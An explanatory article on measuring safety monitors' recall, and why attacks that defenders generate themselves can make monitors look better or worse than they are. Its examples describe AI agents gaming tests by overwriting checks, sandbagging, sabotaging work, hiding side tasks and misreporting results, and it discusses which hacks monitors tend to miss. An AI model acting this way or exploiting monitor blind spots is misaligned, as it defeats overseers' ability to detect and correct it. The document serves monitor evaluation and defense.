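# When self-generated attacks make misleading test sets for safety monitors

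## Safety monitors, recall, and where test attacks come from

A safety monitor is an automated system that scores an AI model's inputs, outputs, or the full transcript of its actions for signs of misuse or misbehavior. Developers run monitors because some users seek help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, and because the model itself may cheat on a task, get around a restriction or, most worrying to developers, sabotage its assigned work. When a score passes a cutoff, the system blocks the exchange or sends it to a person for review. Developers who rely on a monitor need to know how much it misses, which is much harder to measure than how often it raises a false alarm.

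A coding agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files. Suppose someone gives one a broken program and asks it to make the tests pass. The agent replaces the checking function in the test file with one that always reports success, so the tests pass but the program is still broken. This is a reward hack, an action that earns a high score by subverting the measurement instead of doing the task. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) described models subverting tests in this way, and a second language model catching them by reading their written reasoning. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) pooled eleven public datasets of reward hacks and related behavior. In one sample case, almost identical to the example above, an agent working on a number puzzle overwrites the function that verifies its answer.

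### Three kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor is a prompted language model. The developer gives an ordinary model instructions and a transcript and asks for a verdict. Quan and colleagues did this with six off-the-shelf models, which each returned their reasoning and a probability from 0 to 100 that the transcript contained a reward hack. The developer doesn't have to train anything and can change what the monitor looks for by changing the prompt. The drawback is the extra compute, since a second language model has to process everything the first one does.

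A trained classifier is a model whose weights the developer has adjusted on labeled examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic made them by fine-tuning small Claude models on example conversations. They score a response together with the request that led to it, while the main model is still producing the response. The training conversations were synthetic, so the origin of the attacks matters when a developer builds such a monitor as well as when the developer tests it.

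The third kind, a probe, is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. As a language model processes text it computes a long list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). The most basic probe averages these lists over the text and applies a learned weighting:

score = σ( w · (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n + b )

Here xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, n is the number of tokens, training sets w and b, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Because the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes were about as accurate as prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but were fragile when the inputs differed from those in training.

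Developers often combine different kinds of monitors. In one design that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone.

### Recall, false positives and the threshold

Suppose a monitor has scored 100 transcripts that contain an attack and 1,000 harmless ones. The numbers here are made up.

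| Monitor's score | Attacks | Harmless transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 60 | 10 |
| From 0.5 up to 0.8 | 20 | 40 |
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

The threshold is the score at which the monitor flags a transcript. At a given threshold, recall, or the catch rate, is the share of true attacks that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. With the threshold at 0.8, recall is 60% and the false positive rate is 1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises recall to 80% and the false positive rate to 5%. A recall figure is therefore of very little use without its false positive rate.

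AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random attack above a random harmless transcript, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the table, an attack in the top band outscores 990 of the 1,000 harmless transcripts and ties with the other 10, which gives a probability of 99.5%. The probability is 97% for the middle band and 47.5% for the bottom band. Weighting these by the share of attacks in each band gives an AUROC of 0.60 × 0.995 + 0.20 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.475, or about 0.89. This is fairly high, even though the monitor misses 40 attacks in 100 at a 1% false positive rate.

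A threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. At that setting, Quan and colleagues found that GPT-5 Nano flagged 35% of the harmless cases, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2%. Researchers usually choose a false positive rate first, then set the threshold that produces it. In a January 2026 experiment, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, set its thresholds so that monitors flagged 5% of innocent runs. For one pairing of monitor and agent, that threshold was 0.12. Cunningham and colleagues used a far stricter standard, flagging 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and an AI model.

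These procedures need only harmless traffic, which every developer has in bulk, and the traffic can include a few attacks. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is an attack and the monitor in the table has its threshold at 0.8. It will flag 1.006% of all traffic, so the overall flag rate is a very good estimate of its 1% false positive rate. A monitor with the same false positive rate that missed every attack would flag 0.9999%, so the flag rate barely distinguishes the two monitors.

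Measuring recall requires cases already known to be attacks, including ones the monitor would miss. Flagged transcripts cannot provide the missed attacks, because they include only what the monitor caught. In their work on Constitutional Classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% by running their final system alongside live traffic. But to learn how well it withstood attacks, they needed more than 1,700 hours of work by human red-teamers, who try to defeat a system in order to test it.

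### Why defenders make their own attacks

Real cases are scarce. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had tried to get around restrictions, or to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the internal completions the company monitored. Serious cases are rarer still. After finding that Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in late summer 2026. A first pass selected 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and the review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar severity. Because a model did the review, it could have missed a kind of misbehavior that such models fail to recognize.

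A handful of incidents is too small a sample to estimate recall reliably. Anthropic checked one of its monitoring pipelines against three of the four incidents and concluded that it would have flagged two. Even if these three were a random sample of all such incidents, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 9% to 99%.

Test sets also need labels. For coding tasks, a tester can often establish whether a hack took place. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of monitors for coding models, took its labels from hidden tests and a judge, and kept both from the monitor. Deception is much harder to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that calling a transcript strategically deceptive means making a claim about what the model believes and wants, and that researchers currently lack examples they can label with confidence.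 They discuss a model that learned to summarize loan applications under a biased reward, with a penalty for mentioning nationality. It began describing applicants of disfavored nationalities in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The transcript does not show whether the model was planning to conceal something or had just picked up a habit in training, so it is unclear whether a good deception monitor should flag it.

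Some of the behavior developers fear has not happened yet, or at least nobody has recorded it. Developers can't collect a thousand natural examples of a highly capable model carefully sabotaging safety research, so they write the examples themselves. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic use synthetic attacks to assess their monitors of internal agents.

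### Five sources of attacks

Test attacks differ above all in what produced the misbehavior.

The easiest method is to tell a model to misbehave. METR gave agents an ordinary software task and a hidden side task, such as installing a package with a severe known vulnerability. The agents had to finish both without alerting the monitor, which was told only about the ordinary task. Agents mostly acted very suspiciously, and only a small minority of runs contained an interesting attempt at hiding. METR said it did not know how its results would carry over to agents that conceal their side tasks well. Smith and colleagues also worry that a model under such instructions may treat the task as writing fiction. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a scenario in which it was a secret agent lying to the President, it answered with stage directions about its posture and unblinking gaze.

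A tester can also insert an exploit into honest material. Kramár and colleagues made long attack prompts by placing a short harmful request before, after or among harmless code repositories. With agents, the tester adds a hack to an honest transcript, so the label is certain because the tester put the hack there.

Researchers who fine-tune a model to misbehave don't need to instruct it to do so at test time. Anthropic used such a model in a simplified simulation of a real attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the eight production Claude models it tested carried out the simulated attack, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. Fine-tuning can therefore produce attacks when production models produce none, though the attacks come from a model that nobody deploys.

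Natural exploits are misbehavior that nobody asked for, such as the hacks a model finds during training. Examples include Anthropic's four incidents and the test subversion by OpenAI's models. Natural exploits can be hard to distinguish from those produced by fine-tuning. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) examines hacks by models after a round of training that rewarded hacking. No test prompt has to request these hacks, but the researchers chose that training.

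The last source of test attacks is outside attackers, who have their own aims and no stake in the monitor looking good. Developers approximate them by paying strangers, but the results depend on which outsiders they invite. Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty program against one version of their system, and no participant found a single strategy that drew fully detailed answers to all the target questions. Expert red-teamers working outside the program did find such strategies, with substantial effort and automated tools.

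### What the question is

Fix a monitor and a threshold, and write R(s) for its recall on attacks from source s:

R(s) = probability that the score reaches the threshold, given an attack from s

A defender can easily measure R on self-generated attacks, whether they are produced by instruction, insertion or fine-tuning, but wants to know R on natural exploits and real adversaries' attempts. When does the first predict the second? The false positive rate doesn't help answer this, because it depends only on harmless traffic and stays the same whichever attacks the tester picks.

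Testing a monitor on self-generated attacks can make it look better or worse than it is. Kramár and colleagues report results for two probes that perform similarly on short attack prompts written by security experts, with one missing 10% and the other 9%. On the long prompts, the first misses 88% and the second 8%. On a set of well-known jailbreaks (published tricks for slipping a request past a model's safeguards), the first misses only 2% and the second 42%. A tester with only the short prompts would have judged the probes equally good, and would have been far too optimistic about the first on long inputs and too pessimistic about it on jailbreaks. All three sets were the defenders' own, so differences this large can arise without a real adversary.

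Recall can also differ between exploits by different models. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Claude Haiku 4.5 monitored a set of coding tasks, with thresholds set at a 2% false positive rate and the models' reasoning hidden. It caught 86% of the hacks by one model, gpt-oss-20b, and 61% of the hacks by a group of models with different character training. A tester who measured recall only on gpt-oss-20b's hacks would overestimate it for the other group by 25 points, and starting with the other group would lead to an underestimate of the same size.

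Natural misbehavior varies too. Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions in one of the real incidents and about 50% of the actions during the attack in another. A monitor's recall depends on the mixture of exploits it may face, so there is no single natural recall for a test set to match.

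## How a recall figure changes when the attacks change

Recall is an average over attacks, so it depends on which attacks go into the average as well as on the monitor. Let P be the distribution of test attacks, which gives each possible attack its chance of appearing in the test set, and let Q be the distribution of real ones. For a fixed monitor and threshold, let m(x) be 1 if the monitor flags attack x and 0 if it misses it. Summing over all possible attacks,

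R_P = Σ P(x) · m(x)

R_Q = Σ Q(x) · m(x)

Since m is the same in both formulas, any difference between the two recall figures comes from the attacks.

### Case mix

Nobody can list every possible attack, but a tester can sort attacks into types. Overall recall is then the average of the monitor's recall on each type, weighted by how common that type is. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose that reward hacks on coding tasks come in three types.

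| Type of hack | Monitor's recall | Share of test hacks | Share of real hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the tests | 0.98 | 70% | 20% |
| Hard-codes the expected answers | 0.90 | 20% | 30% |
| Solves an easier problem and says nothing | 0.40 | 10% | 50% |

On the test hacks, recall is 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40, or about 91%. On the real hacks it is 0.20 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.40, or about 67%. The same monitor, at the same threshold, misses 33% of real hacks but only 9% of test hacks. The test figure can also be too low. If 90% of real hacks overwrote the tests and the rest hard-coded the answers, real recall would be 97%.

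A similar effect contributed to the 25-point gap in *It's Just a Small Weapon* between recall on gpt-oss-20b's hacks and recall on the character-trained models' hacks. Small samples don't explain a gap of that size, since the researchers had 232 hacks from gpt-oss-20b and 294 from the character-trained models. They attributed the gap mostly to which tasks each model hacked on.

Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, reports a far wider spread in recall for a much simpler monitor made of eight rules. Each rule flags an agent that takes one kind of action and then takes a particular forbidden action within five steps. Zhang derived the rules from attacks on an agent running GPT-4o mini, then left them unchanged and ran the same set of attacks against agents built on eight different models. The models carried out the attacks through different sequences of actions. The rules caught 75%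 of the attacks on DeepSeek's chat model, 69% on GPT-4o mini, 50% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Zhang's explanation is that eight rules can cover at most eight patterns of action, so recall can't exceed the combined share of the eight most common patterns. That ceiling falls as attacks spread over more patterns. New rules derived from Gemini's own attacks did not raise recall on Gemini. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the recall figures, because Zhang extracted the patterns only from attacks that the monitor had missed. A prompted language model isn't limited to a list of patterns, so its recall may vary less.

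In most test sets, the mix of attacks reflects what the testers were able to build. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,010 examples, half of them misbehavior and half harmless counterparts. Safety and permission violations make up 39% of the set, sycophancy and bias 32%, and specification gaming (exploiting loopholes in a task or its scoring) 29%. The researchers describe specification gaming as the hardest category to collect and to detect. They kept an example of it only if two experts agreed on the label and the researchers could construct a clear harmless counterpart. This is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it excludes ambiguous cases. Overall recall on the benchmark gives those cases no weight and specification gaming a weight of 29%, whatever their share in real use.

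Reporting recall for each attack type helps, because a reader who expects a different mix of attacks can compute a new average. That average will still be too high if real attacks of a given type are harder to spot than test attacks of the same type.

### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers met this problem decades ago. Their term for recall is sensitivity, the share of people with a disease who test positive. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a diagnostic test can look better than it is if researchers try it on too narrow a range of patients, either with the disease or without it. This error became known as spectrum bias.

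Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, give the example of carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance measured in the blood. They report that early researchers found raised levels in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum, a sensitivity of 97%. Later researchers tried the test on patients with less advanced cancer and on people with other conditions that might be mistaken for it. Accuracy fell so far that doctors stopped using the test for diagnosis and screening.

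*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why a test's recall depends on which cases are in the study. Many diseases lie on a continuum, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people near the cutoff. Advanced cases lie far from the cutoff, so a test misses few people in a study full of them. Someone who tests a safety monitor only on unmistakable examples of misbehavior, to be sure of the labels, is also selecting cases far from the cutoff.

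Rapid COVID-19 tests show how large the effect can be. They detected about 73% of infections in people with symptoms but an average of 55% in people without symptoms, according to the Cochrane review *Rapid, point-of-care antigen tests for diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (2025). In three of the four kinds of screening program the review examined, the average was about 41% to 42%. The false positive rate stayed below 1% in people with and without symptoms, so the drop would not have shown up in it.

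A 1999 pooled analysis of 184 studies of 218 diagnostic tests estimated how much study design inflates accuracy in general. It used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in someone with the disease divided by the odds in someone without it. This ratio was 3.0 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) when researchers compared known patients with a separate control group as when they tested an ordinary clinical population. If the whole difference were in sensitivity, a reported sensitivity of 90% would correspond to 75% in the clinic, because the odds of detection would drop from 9 to 3.

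Later pooled analyses were less clear. In one, the ratio was 4.9 for studies of severe cases and healthy controls, but only five studies had that design, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37. Another found no statistically significant effect. Selection can also lower apparent accuracy. Studies that enrolled patients because a doctor had referred them for the test reported about half the odds ratio of studies that enrolled them by symptoms. Similarly, a red team that keeps only its most difficult attacks may make a monitor look worse than it is. The medical evidence gives good reason to expect large errors from an unrepresentative set of cases, but it doesn't provide a correction factor for a monitor's recall.

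### How far apart the two figures can be

A tester who doesn't know the real mix can still ask how different P and Q are, and how much that difference could matter. Total variation distance, written TV(P,Q), is a standard measure. Take any collection of attacks, and compare the share of test attacks that fall in it with the share of real attacks that do. The total variation distance is the largest difference that any collection can produce. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. As a formula,

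TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The attacks that the monitor flags are one such collection. Call it A. Recall on the test attacks is the share of them that fall in A, and recall on the real attacks is the share of those that do. The difference between the two shares can't exceed the largest difference for any collection, so

|R_P − R_Q| = |P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ TV(P,Q)

Some monitors give different verdicts on the same transcript in different runs. The result still holds for these monitors if m(x) is the probability that the monitor flags x, because total variation distance also limits how much the average of any score between 0 and 1 can differ between two distributions (*Distributional Generalization*, 2020).

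In the coding example, the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4), or 0.5, if test and real hacks of the same type are alike. The bound therefore allows a gap of up to 50 points, about twice the actual gap of 24. There is always some possible monitor whose gap equals the bound. Here, a monitor that caught every hack that overwrites tests, and no other hacks, would have a recall of 70% on the test hacks and 20% on the real ones.

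The bound holds for every possible monitor, so for most monitors it is larger than the actual change in recall. For example, two sets of transcripts that differ only in file names, dates and formatting can have a distance close to 1, even though a monitor that ignores those details has the same recall on both. A small distance would show that any monitor's recall is similar on the two sets, but a large distance doesn't show whether a particular monitor's recall changes.

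### Telling test attacks from real ones

Nobody can directly compute the distance between two sets of long transcripts, but a tester can train a classifier to tell them apart and measure how well it does. Statisticians call this a classifier two-sample test. The classifier is separate from the monitor. It is given only attacks and predicts whether each one came from the test set or from real use.

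Suppose the classifier sees equal numbers of each, and let B be the collection of attacks that it labels as test attacks. It is right about a share P(B) of the test attacks and a share 1 − Q(B) of the real ones. Its accuracy a is the average of the two:

a = ½ · P(B) + ½ · (1 − Q(B)) = ½ + ½ · (P(B) − Q(B))

Rearranging gives P(B) − Q(B) = 2a − 1. Since B is also a collection of attacks, the total variation distance must be at least this large:

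TV(P,Q) ≥ 2a − 1

A classifier that is right 70% of the time thus implies a distance of at least 0.4, so distance alone can't rule out a 40-point gap between test recall and real recall. There may be no such gap, since the classifier may rely on differences that don't affect the monitor, but a developer can no longer defend the test figure by pointing to how similar the attacks are. Simulated material is often much easier to identify than this. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), models compared simulated safety tests with real transcripts and ranked the simulated one as more realistic in only 1% to 14% of pairs.

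A poor result from the classifier is much less informative. An accuracy of 50% gives a lower bound of zero, which is true of any two sets of attacks. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that the estimate falls short of the true distance by twice the classifier's excess error, which is its error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. If the best possible classifier would reach 80% accuracy and the tester's reaches 55%, the true distance is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.1. To argue that two sets of attacks are alike, a tester has to show that strong classifiers, given enough data, also fail to separate them.

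The accuracy figure has sampling error. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) puts the variance from a finite test set of N held-out transcripts at no more than 1/(4N). If a classifier scores 70% on 100 held-out transcripts, the estimate of 2a − 1 is 0.4 with a standard error of about 0.09, so the tester can be 95% confident only that the distance is at least about 0.25. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, develop bounds that account for this kind of error.

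The larger difficulty is that the test needs a fair sample of real attacks. A developer who has one can run the monitor on it and measure R_Q directly. The classifier is still useful because its result is relevant to every monitor the developer might later test with the same attacks, while a direct measurement covers only one monitor. But the result can only count against the claim that the attacks are similar enough, not establish it.

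### Reweighting the test set

If the tester knows how the real mix differs from the test mix, a natural remedy is to count some test attacks more than others. Give each attack x the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which is how much more common it is among real attacks than in the test set. Then

R_Q = Σ P(x) · w(x) · m(x)

because the P(x) in the weight cancels the P(x) in front. In the coding example, the weights are 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, for overwritten tests, 1.5 for hard-coded answers and 5 for easier problems. Suppose the test set has 500 hacks in the proportions given, and the monitor catches 343 of 350, 90 of 100 and 20 of 50. The weighted catches come to 98 + 135 + 100, or 333 out of 500. This is 67%, the correct figure for the real mix.

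Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because half of it depends on the 50 hacks of the third type. If the counts of each type are fixed, the 95% margin of error grows from about 2 points either way to about 7. Rarer types would need larger weights, and a few transcripts could then determine the result.

Reweighting can't account for attacks that the test set doesn't contain. Their weights would require dividing by P(x), which is zero, and using other test attacks in their place requires a further assumption. Suppose 20% of real hacks belong to a fourth type that the testers never thought of, and the other 80% keep the mix in the table. The known types contribute 0.8 × 0.67, or about 53 points of recall. The monitor may catch none of the fourth type or all of it, so real recall could be anywhere from 53% to 73%. Testing more hacks of the first three types won't narrow that range.

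Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about tests of whether a model produces harmful output. A model can pass every test prompt and still fail on almost every real one if it fails on the kinds of prompts that are rare in the test and common in real use. Passing the test therefore supports a conclusion about deployment only with some assumption about how the distribution of test prompts relates to the distribution of real ones. The same is true of monitors, whose failures are missed attacks rather than harmful outputs.

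Even for known types, the tester has to estimate each type's share of real attacks. An estimate based on attacks the monitor has already flagged will overcount the types that are easy to detect. In the example, flagged real hacks would consist of 29% overwritten tests, 41% hard-coded answers and 30% easier problems, although easier problems make up half of all real hacks. Reweighting to that mix would give a recall of 77%, ten points too high. The shares can also change, since attackers who learn which attacks get through may send more of them.

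Kaur tried to measure how far public tests are from real use. Prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two well-known sets of harmful requests, were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. But most of those queries were ordinary requests, so Kaur concludes that the comparison doesn't show how far the test prompts are from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

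Reweighting by type also assumes that the monitor catches real and test attacks of the same type equally often. If real hard-coding is subtler than the testers' version, the 0.90 in the table is wrong for real hacks, and changing the weights won't fix it. Dividing attacks into narrower types makes the assumption more plausible but leaves fewer test attacks of each type.

### What a confidence interval covers

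Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 200 attacks and it catches 91% of them. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 87% to 95%, yet in the coding example the real figure was 67%. The interval is calculated correctly, but it accounts only for the chance variation in drawing 200 attacks from P, not for how Q differs from P. With 20,000 attacks, the interval would shrink to less than half a point either way, still centered on 91%.

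Such intervals assume that the test questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For self-generated attacks, that population consists of the attacks the same people, prompts and models would have produced if they had continued.

The interval may be too narrow even for that population. Testers often write a few templates and then vary the details, and a monitor that catches one variant will usually catch the others. Let n be the number of attacks, m̄ the average number per template, and ρ the correlation between the monitor's results on two attacks from the same template. If ρ is 0, knowing that the monitor caught one variant gives no clue about the next. If ρ is 1, all variants of a template share the same result. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent attacks that would give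 the same precision, is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m̄ − 1) · ρ)

With 200 attacks from 10 templates, each template has 20. If ρ is 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5, and the effective sample size is about 19. The usual margin of error grows from 4 points to 13, which puts the upper end of the interval above 100%. An interval designed for small samples would run from roughly 71% to 98%.

Making more variants of each template barely increases the effective sample size. Generating five times as many attacks from the same 10 templates would raise it from 19.0 to 19.8. Writing 20 templates with 10 variants each would raise it to 36 while keeping the original total of 200 attacks.

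The size of the correction varies a lot. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of language models on industrial maintenance, has thousands of questions generated from rules, about 45 per rule. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9, so the whole set gave about as much information as 130 independent questions, and the margin of error rose from 1.2 points to 7.5. Miller used existing reading tests, where several questions share a passage, to compare ordinary standard errors with ones that account for this grouping. The corrected error was three times as large on one test and only 10% larger on another. A tester therefore has to estimate ρ from the results, and developers rarely publish enough for anyone else to do so. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures of safety tests by leading developers and found none that reported how much its results depended on one another.

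With only 10 templates, the correction is also unreliable. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that adjust for grouping, because these errors tend to be too small when there are fewer groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compares several methods on simulated grouped data. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

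The same arithmetic applies when all of a developer's attacks come from one source, such as a single team or model, because a monitor's results on them will tend to be alike. If ρ is now the correlation between results on two attacks from the same source, any number of attacks from that source provide at most as much evidence about a different source as 1/ρ independent attacks would. Zhang's eight recall figures vary so much between models that ρ is about 0.27. Thousands of attacks on one of those models would therefore provide less evidence about recall on another than four independent attacks would.

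Zhang's monitor was a narrow set of rules, and a monitor whose recall varied less between attack sources would have a lower ρ. But estimating ρ takes recall figures from several sources, so a developer with only one can't do it. Even with several sources, the calculation assumes that real attackers come from the same pool as the test sources, and the developer can't check that assumption with test attacks alone.

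## How defenders make test attacks and what marks this leaves

A defender who needs hundreds of test attacks usually decides which kinds of misbehavior to cover, produces examples, cleans the transcripts, discards failed attempts and labels the rest. Each step can remove attacks that would occur in real use, or leave marks that real attacks wouldn't have. Developers have described these steps in some detail for three public datasets.

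METR released the first, MALT, in October 2025. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, and covers reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced HackBench, which has 169 transcripts in which an agent doing machine learning research hacks its score. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, which has 517 coding conversations.

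| | MALT | HackBench | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural misbehavior | 103 reward hacks, and some milder behavior | 41 reward hacks | None |
| Misbehavior made for the test | 1,505 runs by one model under instruction | 128 honest runs with a hack inserted | 268 conversations written by one model |
| Harmless cases | 1,014 reviewed, 8,229 presumed harmless | None | 249, written by the same model |

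### Choosing what to cover

Deshpande and colleagues extended an existing taxonomy of reward hacks to 54 kinds, from deleting a failing test to padding code with comments so that it looks thorough, then had a model write examples. This guarantees variety, but the share of each kind in the test set depends on the taxonomy and on how many examples survive review, not on how common that kind is in real use.

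Li and colleagues first tried to collect natural hacks, but agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it. The hacks that did occur were of only a few kinds, such as inventing results or reporting only the best of several random runs. They therefore drew up eight categories of hack and used them to produce three quarters of the final set, HackBench. This makes HackBench better at exposing a monitor's weaknesses, but its average is a poor guide to recall on the hacks these agents commit unprompted, which are concentrated in a few categories.

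Searching for natural cases is also biased. METR looked for reward hacks among runs with anomalous scores, searched transcripts for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and had a model classify some of the rest. All three searches could miss a hack that raised the score modestly and whose transcript contained none of those words. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol screen their transcripts, and people then checked the candidates, so a language model flagged every natural hack in HackBench. Recall is probably higher on these hacks than on all natural hacks, at least for monitors that resemble the screener.

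Even natural cases may come mostly from one source. OpenAI's o3 model accounts for more than 40 of MALT's natural reward hacks. METR warns that label frequencies in the dataset don't reflect how often the behaviors occur.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) illustrates the trade-off between certainty and coverage. The researchers planted two opportunities to cheat in a set of coding tasks: a hidden solution and readable test files. Their software records every time an agent uses one. Each recorded hack is therefore genuine, but the software can't detect any other kind, and the researchers describe their hack rates as a lower bound. Testing a monitor on these hacks would measure its recall reliably, but only for those two kinds.

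### Producing the misbehavior

METR produced its 1,505 prompted runs by using system prompts to instruct an agent to sandbag. Depending on the prompt, the agent had to sabotage the task outright, refuse with an innocent-sounding excuse, or perform like a weaker model. It also had to keep its code and output from giving it away. All these runs come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its developer made its raw reasoning available, and it followed the instructions far more consistently than the DeepSeek and Qwen models METR tried.

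That was a practical choice, but it tied the misbehavior to one model. METR tested its monitors against 1,014 harmless runs that it had reviewed, and 988 of those came from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A classifier that recognized Claude 3.7 Sonnet's writing could separate most of the sandbagging from most of the harmless runs by writing style alone. There is no sign that METR's own monitors did this. They were prompted language models with no training on the dataset, and telling them which model the agent was made no difference to their performance. The risk is greater for a monitor trained on such data, because training rewards any feature that separates the two groups.

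METR also tried to prompt models to reward hack, but this did not work very well, so its reward hacking examples are natural, while most of its sandbagging examples are prompted. The best monitor's headline AUROC was 0.96 on reward hacking and 0.91 on sandbagging. At a 5% false positive rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacks and 78% of the sandbagging. These results don't show that natural misbehavior is easier to detect, because the two sets of examples differ in the type of misbehavior as well as its origin.

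Li and colleagues inserted hacks into honest runs. They took a real transcript, picked a category of hack, and had the model GLM-5.2 write commands that carried it out. GLM-5.2 then changed any later output that the new commands would have affected, but left the agent's original commands unchanged. For example, if an inserted command overwrites a results file, the output of a later command that prints the file has to show the false result.

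Editing a transcript avoids the problem of a model announcing its instructions, because no agent received any. It may leave other marks. After faking a result, a real agent might stop working on the problem, cover its tracks or describe the result in its report, while the agent in an edited transcript carries on with honest work. The style can change too. GPT-5.5 produced some of the original runs, so in those the hack and the commands around it come from different models. These marks could make a hack easier to find, but it could also be harder to find because the agent neither plans it beforehand nor uses it afterwards.

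The length of the transcripts alone makes the hacks hard to find. The median HackBench transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, of which one is a hack.

TRACE is the furthest from real use, because no agent carried out any of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each conversation in full, including the user's messages, the commands and their supposed output. Its instructions for conversations containing a hack were to search the web for real incidents, choose an original setting, let the hack emerge gradually, and make it subtle enough to require careful reading but still clearly detectable. The harmless conversations came from a second prompt, which required thorough work, proper testing and honest reporting.

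Three software engineers gave the conversations an average realism rating of 2.96 out of 3. This is good evidence that individual conversations look plausible, but it doesn't show that the collection resembles real use, because a reader who sees one conversation at a time can't tell whether the same habits run through hundreds of them. A real coding agent may also hack without leaving clear signs, and a real program can fail in ways that a model's fictional output wouldn't include.

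Invented users can make monitors look worse. In some TRACE conversations, the user misses the hack and accepts the result. Deshpande and colleagues found that monitors often treated this acceptance as proof that nothing was wrong. Real users also accept flawed work, but how often the invented users do so depends on the model that wrote them, and that frequency affects the measured recall.

### Cleaning the transcript

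Claude 3.7 Sonnet often mentioned in its reasoning that it was supposed to sabotage the task. A monitor could catch such a run just by noticing the instruction, which a model acting on its own would not have. METR therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the reasoning to remove these mentions. In one example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task", and the rest of the reasoning stayed the same.

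METR ran the reasoning in every transcript, including the natural and harmless ones, through the same editing procedure so that the editing itself wouldn't distinguish the groups. Staff checked a hundred runs for needless or misplaced edits and found none, but METR gives no figure for mentions of the instruction that the editor missed.

A larger problem is that the edit leaves in an explicit statement of intent. A model that sandbags on its own initiative may never write that it wants to sabotage a task. The edit also leaves in some of the instruction's logic. In another of METR's edited examples, the agent still reasons that it should sabotage the task because it concerns cybersecurity. Singling out one subject makes sense in a prompt, but it would be odd for a model to invent that rule by itself.

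In two experiments, METR hid the agent's reasoning from the monitor. This made little difference for reward hacking, though few of those runs had visible reasoning to begin with. It clearly lowered the monitor's performance on sandbagging, which METR attributes to behavior that appears only in the reasoning, such as an agent deliberating about how hard to try. Recall on sandbagging therefore depends partly on text that the instructions shaped and the editor rewrote.

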